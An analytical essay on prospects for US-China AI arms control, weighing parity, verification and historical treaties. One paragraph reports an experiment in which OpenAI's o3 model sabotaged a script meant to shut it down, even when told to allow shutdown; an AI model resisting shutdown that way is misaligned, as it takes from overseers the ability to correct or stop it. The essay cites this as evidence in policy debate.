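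Dodge and Hochberg offer two reasons why Beijing would want AI arms control. The first is that it intends to cheat. They argue that the law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet record under nuclear treaties. The second reason is that China is behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop American AI as quickly as possible.

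Their argument about advantage is weaker than it looks, because a government should compare an agreement with the race it would otherwise face. In the example with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, an agreement raises the leader's payoff from 0.96 to 1 and the follower's from 0.24 to 1. The follower gains far more, but the leader also gains, so refusing makes sense only if the leader cares more about its rival's gain than about its own.

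Dodge and Hochberg also do not weigh the danger of racing against its benefits. They describe AI systems as developing "a mind of their own", and cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to find some way to control the spread of the most advanced capabilities. If they take that evidence seriously, their case for going as fast as possible should account for the danger of doing so.

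The alternative they recommend is also weaker than their conclusion implies. They cite estimates that the West will keep its hold on key technologies for another five to ten years, but they expect it to last ten only with strict controls. They also say existing controls leak badly, citing eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted American chips through cloud services. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of the article, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.) And if Beijing were so eager for arms control, it would probably have proposed limits in 2026, but there is no public sign that it did.

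Another reply, made in Lawfare after the Chinese company DeepSeek's advances, is that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Cooperation could let both superpowers reach transformative AI at about the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. That fits the model, where an even race is worth only 0.675 to each side. The argument will not persuade anyone who expects the American lead to grow.

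The charge of cheating is the most serious part of the objection. An American president who expected Chinese companies to break an agreement in secret would value the agreement at well under 1. Arguments about shared danger would not fully make up the difference, so the president would need a way to catch the companies cheating.

### Common enemies and the fear of falling behind

The two governments' interests overlap most on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, which doesn't reduce either country's chance of winning the race. Bessent gave this as the aim of the talks planned in May, according to Semafor. That aim is compatible with keeping the United States' lead over China, which he told CNBC was "of utmost importance", as The Daily Signal reported. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) likewise argues that Washington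 can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China or slowing down.

Even here, American and Chinese interests overlap only partly. Chinese companies win users abroad with open-weight models, while most American frontier models are closed, so a strict rule against spreading the most capable models would hurt China more. Governments also use the tools they want to keep from others. Dodge and Hochberg note that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code software to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. An agreement on non-state actors would not cover such operations.

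Daley considers a bargain that asks for more than this but stops short of a cap. Each government would declare its large training runs in advance and accept some monitoring of them. Both could keep developing AI and would be less likely to be caught by surprise. This makes sense if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the government in the lead does expect a monopoly, it would give up part of its advantage by declaring its runs.

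Fear of falling behind differs from fear of terrorists or runaway AI, because a government can accept that racing is dangerous and still think it more dangerous to stop alone. David Sacks, a former Trump official, answered the laboratory leaders' September appeal by arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought that Trump and Xi could at least make cooperation politically easier by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, according to ABC News. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, similarly thought narrow cooperation on the worst risks was more likely than a sweeping slowdown.

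Amodei accepts part of David Sacks's argument. He writes that companies in democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as their lead over China, because any longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. With a lead of some months, American companies could do some months of extra safety work. The "year or two" that Amodei wants would probably require China to slow down as well.

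## Whether the rivals must first be equal in capability

China would have to accept that slowdown while still behind, and analysts disagree about whether a country in that position would. Parity here means rough equality in the capability that an agreement would limit. Some analysts think serious negotiation has to wait until China reaches parity. Others think China will accept limits only after losing hope of reaching parity. Still others think it might sign while behind, but not if the agreement kept it there.

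### How far behind China is

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best American model was only as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Finke puts the lag at about seven months, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which McGuire published shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, puts it at eight months without explaining how he reached that figure.

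Estimates of the capability gap based on released models miss any models that laboratories withhold, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Governments have misjudged such gaps before. Around 1960, Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) refers to this mistake in its title and argues that people misread China's capabilities when they expect it to win if American companies slow down.

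The gap in chips is much wider. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* puts Chinese chips at least one generation behind. It is an advocacy paper that calls for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

Converting the second gap into time makes it comparable with the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical study of how long an AI pause could last, assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a fiftyfold shortfall is about 5.6 doublings, or 34 months. This overstates China's disadvantage, because the 2 percent covers only chips made in China, and Chinese companies also use chips they import, smuggle or rent abroad. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*,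 these companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's older H200 chips, and with enough of them might train models that compete with American ones.

The gap between Chinese and American models can narrow even while American companies are adding chips far faster, because a model is much easier to copy than a chip factory. Chinese companies learn from published research and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how they have also adapted to the chip shortage by turning to models that need less computation and to software that gets more out of the chips they have.

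In Gan's model, a follower six months behind initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This figure follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. There is less to copy as the gap closes, so the follower needs twelve months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped completely. A chip shortage also limits a company after it finishes an AI model, because it needs chips to serve customers and run large numbers of AI agents.

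Whether China is close to parity therefore depends on what the agreement limits. If each country froze its models where they stood, the United States would keep a lead of some months. If the agreement instead capped training runs at a level low enough for both to reach, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could catch up to the cap, and the American advantage in chips would matter much less.

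### Waiting for parity

*Before parity*, an unsigned newsletter essay published by China Books Review in April 2026, argues that a credible conversation about controlling AI "will not be possible until Beijing holds comparable capabilities". It draws on nuclear history, with China in the role of the Soviet Union. The reasoning seems to be that a government that is behind puts its effort into catching up and sees any limit as a way of holding it down. The essay adds that China has more reason to sabotage American AI the further behind it feels, and that once it has caught up, it has a position of its own to protect.

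The essayist doesn't want Washington to sit idle until then, and proposes that the two governments use the May summit to settle some principles:

- Neither country targets the other's civilian infrastructure.
- When a new model crosses a defined threshold above the state of the art, defenders get a period to catch up. China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook the American ones.
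- Closer engagement depends on measurable changes in China's conduct in cyberspace.
- Both declare an interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, including through stronger safeguards in hardware.

In exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could make capped use of Mythos to look for security flaws in the software of selected Chinese firms. The two governments could also extend their promise on human control from nuclear weapons to biological threats.

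These interim steps are hard to reconcile with the main claim. A catch-up period for defenders would limit the release of models, which is more than the United States and China agreed to at any of their three summits in 2026. If China would accept that limit while behind, parity is not a precondition for every limit. The essay also gives no figure for "comparable". It cites Amodei's belief that Chinese developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months, but by then American laboratories would have something better. China might therefore never meet a strict standard, though a lag of seven or eight months may already satisfy a looser one.

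A defender of the essay could reply that only verified controls need parity, because they demand more of each country than principles do. Daley gives this some support, writing that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability. But the essay's proposed order is risky. If the essay is right, the two countries would begin serious negotiation when both had the most dangerous models.

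### Widening the lead first

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who led work on China and AI in Biden's National Security Council, recommends nearly the opposite. He argues that as long as Chinese leaders think they can close the eight-month gap, they will refuse limits that would stop them and will use safety talks to seek technology. He wants Washington to stop Chinese companies from buying American chips, smuggling them, renting them through the cloud or making their own with American tools, which he estimates could extend the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own in return for modest limits on the United States. He also expects Beijing to comply, because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating and to help punish it.

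McGuire writes that frontier models, which he regards as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, double in capability every four months. At that rate, the change he wants, from an eight-month lead to a twenty-four-month lead, would widen the capability gap from a factor of 4 (2²) to a factor of 64 (2⁶).

The argument's doubtful step is that fear will lead the weaker side to accept a treaty. A government that finds itself 64 times weaker may want one, but it may also steal, sabotage or spend more, as China Books Review's essayist expects. The plan also changes the leader's incentives. In the payoff model of the previous section, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a leader whose chance of winning rose from 80 to 90 percent would stop wanting an agreement and prefer to race. McGuire acknowledges that China would have little leverage in the talks he hopes for, but he doesn't explain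 why Washington would then accept even modest limits on itself.

The United States has not tried the full version of this policy. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* on 2 December 2026 that the country still had to choose between making deals over technology and strictly enforcing its controls, and that something in between was more likely than either.

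Some evidence suggests that lesser pressure gets Beijing's attention. Mark Beall, formerly the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China before the May summit. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recounts that they complained about export controls, then about limits on remote computing and lists of banned companies, always in that order, before asking to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall concludes that the pressure is working, and that Geneva failed for lack of it. But McGuire himself writes that China had long wanted an AI dialogue, so its interest in one in 2026 can't all be due to pressure. A request to talk about risk also isn't an offer to accept limits.

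McGuire's best answer is that the two alternatives he considers are worse: letting China catch up and trusting it to behave, or waiting for a disaster to change Chinese minds. If pressure fails to produce a treaty, the United States at least keeps a larger lead. This argument is good if the main danger is Chinese AI, but much weaker if the main danger is losing control of AI, because a larger American lead does nothing by itself to make American models safe.

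### A mutual deal, under threat

Simon Goldstein and Salib read Chinese motives in the opposite way from McGuire, who would use the prospect of staying second to make Beijing sign. They think Beijing will refuse permanent second place, so they propose a mutual agreement backed by a threat of "throttling". With that threat in place, China compares the agreement with something worse than the present race.

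The phrase *Trade Throttling for Pacing* in Goldstein and Salib's title can mean two things. Washington could cut off trade with China until it agreed to slow down, or it could offer not to throttle China's AI industry in exchange for a slowdown. Either way, the threat works only if Chinese leaders believe that Washington will carry it out if they refuse and stop if they agree. Goldstein and Salib therefore need pressure that Washington can lift, which is their biggest practical difference from McGuire, who would apply the pressure first and keep the lead it produced.

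Both promises are hard to believe. The United States has been threatening China over trade for years, and a contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that its repeated 90-day pauses on tariffs were losing their credibility as leverage. Washington was also trying to secure Chinese critical minerals and magnets, which Beijing could withhold in response. Much of what Washington could threaten on chips is already in force, so it would have to threaten China with what remains or offer to ease some of its controls. Offering to ease controls leads to the bargain known as chips for safety, which has its own problems.

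"Mutual" also needs a definition. If both countries pause where they are, the terms are identical but China stays second. If both may advance to a common ceiling, China catches up, which would take about a year on Gan's figures. An American president would then give up the whole lead in models within a single term. Perhaps the two sides could compromise on a ceiling that China reached only after several years of good behaviour, but they would have to bargain over the schedule, and the model in the previous section suggests that a leader confident of winning would want a lot in return.

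### Chinese distrust of agreements with a stronger power

McGuire's disagreement with Goldstein and Salib depends on how Chinese leaders think about being behind. Much of the evidence suggests that they regard arms control as something strong countries impose on weak ones. McGuire reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army have called it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Beall heard the same view in Beijing. When reminded that Washington and Moscow had spent more than a decade building nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

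McGuire and Beall both want more pressure on China, so they have a reason to repeat such remarks. But Chinese officials have said similar things in public. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia if the United States first came down to China's level. China then had less than a tenth as many warheads as the United States. Few statements make parity so explicit a precondition, but Fu surely knew that Washington would reject it, so his offer was partly a polite refusal to join the talks.

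On AI, the suspicion extends to people who want to slow down. Before the September talks, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Later that month, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on Chinese commentary in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), citing experts who thought that Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one both aimed to hold China back. If Chinese leaders believe this, both an American offer to slow down and an American refusal will look like tricks.

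It is hard to know how far they believe it. Commentary in state-linked media is partly a bargaining tactic, and China's record is more mixed than the rhetoric. In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after carrying out 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States. Neither country ratified the treaty, which would have made that gap in experience permanent, but China was evidently willing to accept the disadvantage, presumably because it thought 45 tests were enough. A country might likewise accept being second in AI if it thought its own AI was good enough for its security, but McGuire's plan would make sure that China did not feel that secure.

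### Three earlier negotiations

Three episodes in arms control history cover the main possibilities: a monopoly, a clear ranking of the rivals, and two arsenals of similar overall strength.

| Negotiation | Balance at the time | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only the United States had atomic bombs | International control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere; the United States disarms once controls are working | The Soviet Union refused |
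| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States had the largest navies, followed by Japan | Battleships and battlecruisers: 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan withdrew |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | The Soviet Union had more missile launchers, the United States more bombers and warheads | Land-based launchers: 1,054 American, 1,618 Soviet. Submarine launchers: up to 710 American, 950 Soviet | Both sides kept to it past its five-year term |

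Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control nuclear materials from the mine onwards, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union proposed reversing the order, so that the United States would destroy its bombs before inspection began, and insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own bomb project, while the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb even after disarming. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

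This fits the claim that a country far behind won't accept limits, and it counts heavily against McGuire. A monopoly is the widest possible lead, and the American one made Moscow work harder. Americans even thought they held a chokepoint. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore and thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. McGuire could correctly answer that advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find. He could add that the United States of 1946 could not see what was happening inside the Soviet Union, whereas he expects superior AI to reveal cheating. The episode also doesn't show that parity would have produced a deal, since Stalin disliked foreign inspectors and probably would have disliked them even if the two countries had been equals.

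The Washington Naval Treaty is the best evidence that a country will sign an agreement that leaves it weaker than its rival. Japan's naval planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about 1.5 times the size of the defender's. With 70 percent of the American tonnage, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times the size of its own and could expect to hold it off. With 60 percent, it would face one 1.67 times as large. Japan asked for 70 percent but accepted 60 in return for an American and British promise not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific possessions, which meant an American fleet would have to fight far from any strong base. Without a treaty, Japan also faced a naval building race against a much richer country.

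So Japan could accept less than equality, as long as it had enough to feel safe. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, which surveys why states sign such treaties, treats the limit on bases as an attempt to favour defence over attack, and the ratio as something the United States and Britain imposed for their own advantage. It also notes that Japan later cheated on its naval commitments. Japan asked for equality in 1934, did not get it, and gave notice that it would leave. The fixed rank order had lasted more than a decade, which is a long time in AI, but Japan never accepted it as permanent. In this respect the case supports Goldstein and Salib.

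Britain still had the larger navy when it signed the treaty in 1922, but it could see that the Americans had the money to overtake it, and it agreed to parity. Equality between the two navies was therefore a result of the negotiation, not a condition for it.

A proposal in AI Frontiers resembles the naval ratio. It would have the United States use chip exports to hold its advantage in computing power at a fixed, favourable level instead of making it as large as possible. This would be a unilateral policy, not a treaty, but Chinese companies would get some chips and know how far behind to expect to be. The comparison is imperfect because a battleship took years to build and did not help to design the next one. If a lead in AI helps a country extend that lead, a rival that accepts 60 percent this year may have much less later, so it has more reason to refuse than Japan had.

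The SALT I limits of 1972 froze the United States and the Soviet Union at roughly the number of missile launchers each had or was building, which left the Soviet Union with many more. The limits did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was well ahead. Each government could tell itself that its advantages made up for the other's. The two arsenals therefore had to be comparable overall, but not exactly equal.

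The timing supports that reading. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic bombers and missiles. The United States was far ahead, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. By the time the SALT talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many land-based missiles as the United States. This is the strongest evidence for *Before parity*. But satellites also allowed both governments to check some agreements without inspectors on the ground, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. Rough parity and a way to count missiles arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell from SALT I which mattered more.

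The Soviet Union had also signed the 1963 test ban when it had far fewer warheads than the United States. The ban put no cap on either arsenal, so it didn't lock in the Soviet disadvantage. Parity seems to matter most when an agreement would fix the size of the forces. For AI, the same reasoning suggests that China could accept rules on testing, reporting or dangerous uses well before it would accept a cap on its models.

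The United States began to demand equal limits only after SALT I. Senator Henry Jackson objected to the agreement's higher ceilings for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 Congress asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. SALT II, signed in 1979, accordingly set equal totals. A president who negotiated an AI treaty that let China catch up could expect a similar objection, so pressure for equality may come from the leading country's own legislature as well as from the country that is behind.

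### Unequal agreements, and the trouble with equal ones

Egel and Vaynman argue that states need not be at rough parity to want arms control. A treaty can preserve a state's lead, although analysts often assume that a state will never limit a weapon in which it is ahead. The weaker state may still prefer the treaty to the alternative. Their examples are the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany in return for letting it remain a sovereign country, and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and other powers lifted sanctions. They also mention New START, the 2010 treaty that set the same overall limits for the United States and Russia but let each choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers.

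These examples refute parity as a general rule, but they are less helpful for China, because Germany had just lost a war and Iran was a much weaker country under heavy sanctions. Neither arrangement lasted well, since Germany rearmed and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. The Iranian case is more useful because it shows a form that an unequal AI agreement could take. One side accepts limits and the other gives something other than limits in return, as Goldstein and Salib's threat of throttling would require. It also shows the risk to the weaker side that a new president will stop honoring the agreement.

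Parity may even make an agreement harder to keep. Gan considers how long one country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed development during a pause. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries start with equally capable models, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. In Gan's example, the agreement then holds only if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months to decide the contest.

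Gan's numbers come from a scenario and assumed payoffs and are not a forecast. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, since two evenly matched countries have little warning when one of them speeds up. Near parity, China may be most likely to negotiate, but cheating could also be most tempting. A country that leads by some months can tolerate discovering a violation late. But, as Daley warns, a leader that expects a large advantage to last has little reason to join at all. Negotiation may be easiest when the American lead is some months long and neither growing quickly nor about to vanish. If the estimates of seven to eight months are right, the two countries were close to that balance in 2026.

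## Whether each side must first recognise the other's separate capability

An agreement may also depend on what each government will acknowledge about the other's position, however wide the gap between them. Recognition can take three forms. Factual recognition is an agreed account of what each side has, such as a list of missiles. Status recognition means treating the other side as an equal, whatever it has. Legal recognition places a state in a treaty category that carries rights, such as "nuclear-weapon state". A government can grant one form and withhold the others. For example, Washington could count every AI chip in China without treating China as an equal.

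### Agreeing on what each side has

A freeze, a ratio or a percentage cut means little until the parties know their starting numbers. The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to agree on those numbers before they began the SALT II talks. They negotiated for more than six years and settled the totals along the way. When they signed the treaty in 1979, they exchanged totals for the missile launchers and heavy bombers it covered: 2,283 American and 2,504 Soviet. The final ceiling was 2,250, so the Americans would have had to give up 33 and the Soviets 254.

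SALT I required less disclosure than later arms control treaties. It barred both sides from starting to build new land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, but the figure of 1,618 Soviet launchers was an American count, not a Soviet declaration. The two governments checked compliance by satellite. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that under later treaties, including START, each government also reported the number, type and location of all the weapons the treaty limited.

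AI is a poor candidate for the SALT I method. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo, but it can't count the chips inside a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore start with a declaration. Each government would report its AI chips, inspectors would visit the data centres to count them, and cameras would then show whether any chips left. Built on that approach, a baseline declaration would probably contain:

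- the number, type, owner and location of all chips above an agreed level of performance
- the factories that make such chips, and their output
- a register of what the large data centres have been computing
- the models that each country's developers have already trained above an agreed size.

The register would let a data centre show that it had too little unexplained chip time for a banned training run. Even fairly small sites would have to keep a register, because developers can spread a run over many locations. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a cluster that could contribute to a large run.

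Small omissions could matter a great deal. By the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 1,600 undeclared H100 chips could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about a week. Inspectors could also miss such omissions. According to Baker's nuclear history, international inspectors once concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. In every known case, though, the weapons programme ended or was discovered before it produced a bomb.

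The two governments would also argue about how to count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would count towards the host country's total if sorted by territory and towards China's if sorted by user. Beijing might also be reluctant to list chips smuggled in against American rules.

Measuring what models can do is harder still. A missile launcher is a separate object that looks much the same from year to year, but a developer can copy a model, improve it after training or keep it secret. If the governments tested each other's models, each would have to know that it had been given the real one and protect its own secrets during the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that even then, the science of evaluation is too young for testers to verify many important properties.

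The two countries also disagree on which measurements matter. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March. It adds that China leads in patents, publications and robotics, while American private investment in AI is about 23 times China's. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", which could be true even if all of these figures are correct.

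Negotiators could avoid arguing about who is ahead by limiting chips or by setting the same ceiling for everyone's training runs. Inspectors would still need a chip count to enforce a common ceiling.

### Being treated as an equal

American officials have moved towards treating China as an equal, but not consistently. In May Bessent called the two countries "AI superpowers" while insisting that the United States was "the undisputed leader in the world", Semafor reported. In September he called them the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". By 10 November he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", and a dialogue to prevent misunderstanding "between our two systems", according to The Straits Times.

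The Fudan researchers interpret the May remarks as the first public American admission that China was a peer. That reading is generous, because Bessent also attributed the talks to America's lead, and the researchers quote him as wanting to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026: *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

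Chinese officials speak of the two countries without ranking them. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun ties the AI dialogue to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October that both countries had "the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua also reported that Xi spoke in Shenzhen of "two major countries" finding the right way to get along.

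Both governments now use the word "reciprocity", and that may be enough for talks to begin. Reciprocity concerns how they treat each other, so Bessent can offer it and still say that America is ahead. *Divergence without divorce* (Chen and Chen, 2025) cites a stronger view from Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, who thinks American policymakers must quickly get comfortable with the two countries working side by side at the frontier of AI.

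Status has practical effects when one government writes the rules alone. Around the May summit, Washington reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 for each. The conditions included a share of the revenue for the US government and testing in the United States. The Fudan researchers say that Beijing could see accepting such terms as recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. Cai Cuihong's warning about compliance schemes designed in Washington reflects the same concern. The Fudan researchers also mention fears of tampering and the growth of China's own chip industry, so status was at most one reason among several.

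The main precedent for putting equal status in writing is the *Basic Principles of Relations*, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 29 May 1972. The document based US-Soviet relations on "sovereignty, equality, non-interference in internal affairs and mutual advantage", and rejected efforts by either side to gain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense. It listed recognition of each other's security interests, "based on the principle of equality", among the "prerequisites" for peaceful relations.

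Despite that word, recognition did not come first, since Nixon and Brezhnev had signed SALT I three days earlier. But the principles carried over into the next round of talks. In a 1973 document, the two governments promised that new limits would rest on recognition of their "equal security interests". They aimed to sign a new agreement in 1974 but did not sign one until 1979.

American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* sharply criticises the 1972 declaration, saying that the Soviets drafted it, the Americans accepted it with no significant changes, and it "papered over" the conflicts at the heart of the rivalry. In October 1973 Washington put its forces on worldwide alert because it feared Soviet intervention in the Middle East. Trump and Xi's "strategic stability" could disappoint the United States and China in the same way, since they already disagree about what it means. On this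 evidence, equal status makes an agreement easier for the weaker side to accept but does little to settle what the agreement should contain.

### A legal line and the race to cross it

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, negotiators turned nuclear capability into a legal category. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified.

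Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise never to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. The five promise not to pass on their weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. They need not accept the inspections required of other members, and any one of them can block an amendment.

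A cut-off date like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rewards countries that acquire the capability before it. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, about 26 months before the cut-off. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it has stayed out.

The drafters reduced the temptation to rush by choosing a cutoff date eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. Governments still had plenty of warning, because the UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961. But there is little sign that anyone hurried for this reason. China had begun its programme in the 1950s and was determined to test despite the 1963 ban (National Security Archive, 2003). The incentive to rush is clear in theory, but nuclear history does not show how strong it is.

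The incentive to cross a capability threshold could be stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because crossing it might be cheap. Suppose a treaty gave special rights to every state whose laboratories had trained a model using 10²⁵ operations. On the draft treaty's figures, a government could buy 1,000 H100s for about $31 million and reach that total in about four months. Real training leaves much of a chip's capacity unused, so it might take a year. The government would qualify even if the model performed poorly, so reaching the total would be weaker evidence of capability than a nuclear explosion, which is hard to fake.

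Setting the cut-off in the past would prevent such a rush, provided that the date fell before other governments began to expect a cut-off. Countries that had only just missed it would have the same grievance as India. A privileged category also does not guarantee that its members will join. France and China were entitled to nuclear-weapon status from the start, but stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

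### Limits without recognition

Governments have agreed on real limits without granting each other much recognition. The 1963 test ban had to accommodate East Germany, which the United States and Britain did not recognise as a state.

The negotiators solved the problem by making the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all depositaries of the test ban. A depositary is a government or organisation that keeps the original of a treaty and records who has joined. The *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) includes the provision for three originals. A government could sign in whichever of the three capitals would accept its signature.

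East Germany signed the test-ban treaty in Moscow. When the Soviet Union sent Britain its list of signatories, Britain refused to accept the notice about East Germany, as The Press' *Test-Ban Signing* (1963) reported. West Germany signed in London three days after the refusal, according to the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List*.

In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), President John F. Kennedy assured senators that joining the treaty could not "even imply recognition" of any unrecognised regime. A month later he repeated the point about East Germany in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963). Time's *Cold War* describes West German fears that the test ban, combined with a proposed non-aggression pact, would raise East Germany's standing. Kennedy replied that countries which did not recognise each other still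 signed treaties, as the United States and Communist China had done over Laos.

East Germany had no nuclear weapons, so the dispute was over its statehood, not its capability. For AI, the closest parallel is Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced processors. A chip count would be badly incomplete without them, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would probably refuse to sign a treaty beside it. Having several depositaries might not overcome that refusal. A separate inspection arrangement might work better. International inspectors still check Taiwan's nuclear facilities, although it lost its UN seat in 1971.

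The test ban also did not require the other forms of recognition. Neither superpower had to declare its stockpile, because a ban on explosions in the atmosphere applies equally to a country with ten bombs and one with ten thousand. Kennedy did not present the Soviet Union as an equal either. He told the Senate that the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other nation and would keep using it. A country that is ahead can evidently agree to limits while boasting of its lead, if the other side tolerates it.

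Weaker forms of contact require even less recognition. Parallel national action requires none, and officials in the AI dialogue can compare ways of testing models without declaring how many chips they have. Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel would change the balance of AI power.

| Kind of agreement | Agreed account of what each side has | Treatment as an equal party | Legal category |
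|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national action | No | No | No |
| Dialogue or incident channel | No, though an alert system needs a shared definition of an incident | Equal standing in the talks | No |
| Ban on a particular use | No | The same rule for both | No |
| Common ceiling on training runs | Chips, so that inspectors can check compliance | The same ceiling and inspections | No |
| Freeze, ratio or percentage cut | Chips, and models too if it limits them | Equal say in running the agreement, even if the limits differ | No |
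| Ban on new frontier powers | Proof of which states already qualify | Yes, among the states that qualify | Yes |

The entries on status are the least certain, because a government under enough pressure may accept unequal treatment. An agreement that sets numbers is harder to reach without factual recognition, but negotiators can establish that recognition during the talks. Legal recognition is necessary only when some states want to keep a capability and deny it to others.

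### What middle powers would gain or lose

Countries such as France, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates want advanced AI of their own but can't match the United States or China. They would probably gain from a common ceiling on training compute, because it would hold back the leaders most and so let others catch up. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would still constrain the Emirates, since an institute in Abu Dhabi used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ to train its Falcon 180B model in 2023, but they would give up far less than the United States.

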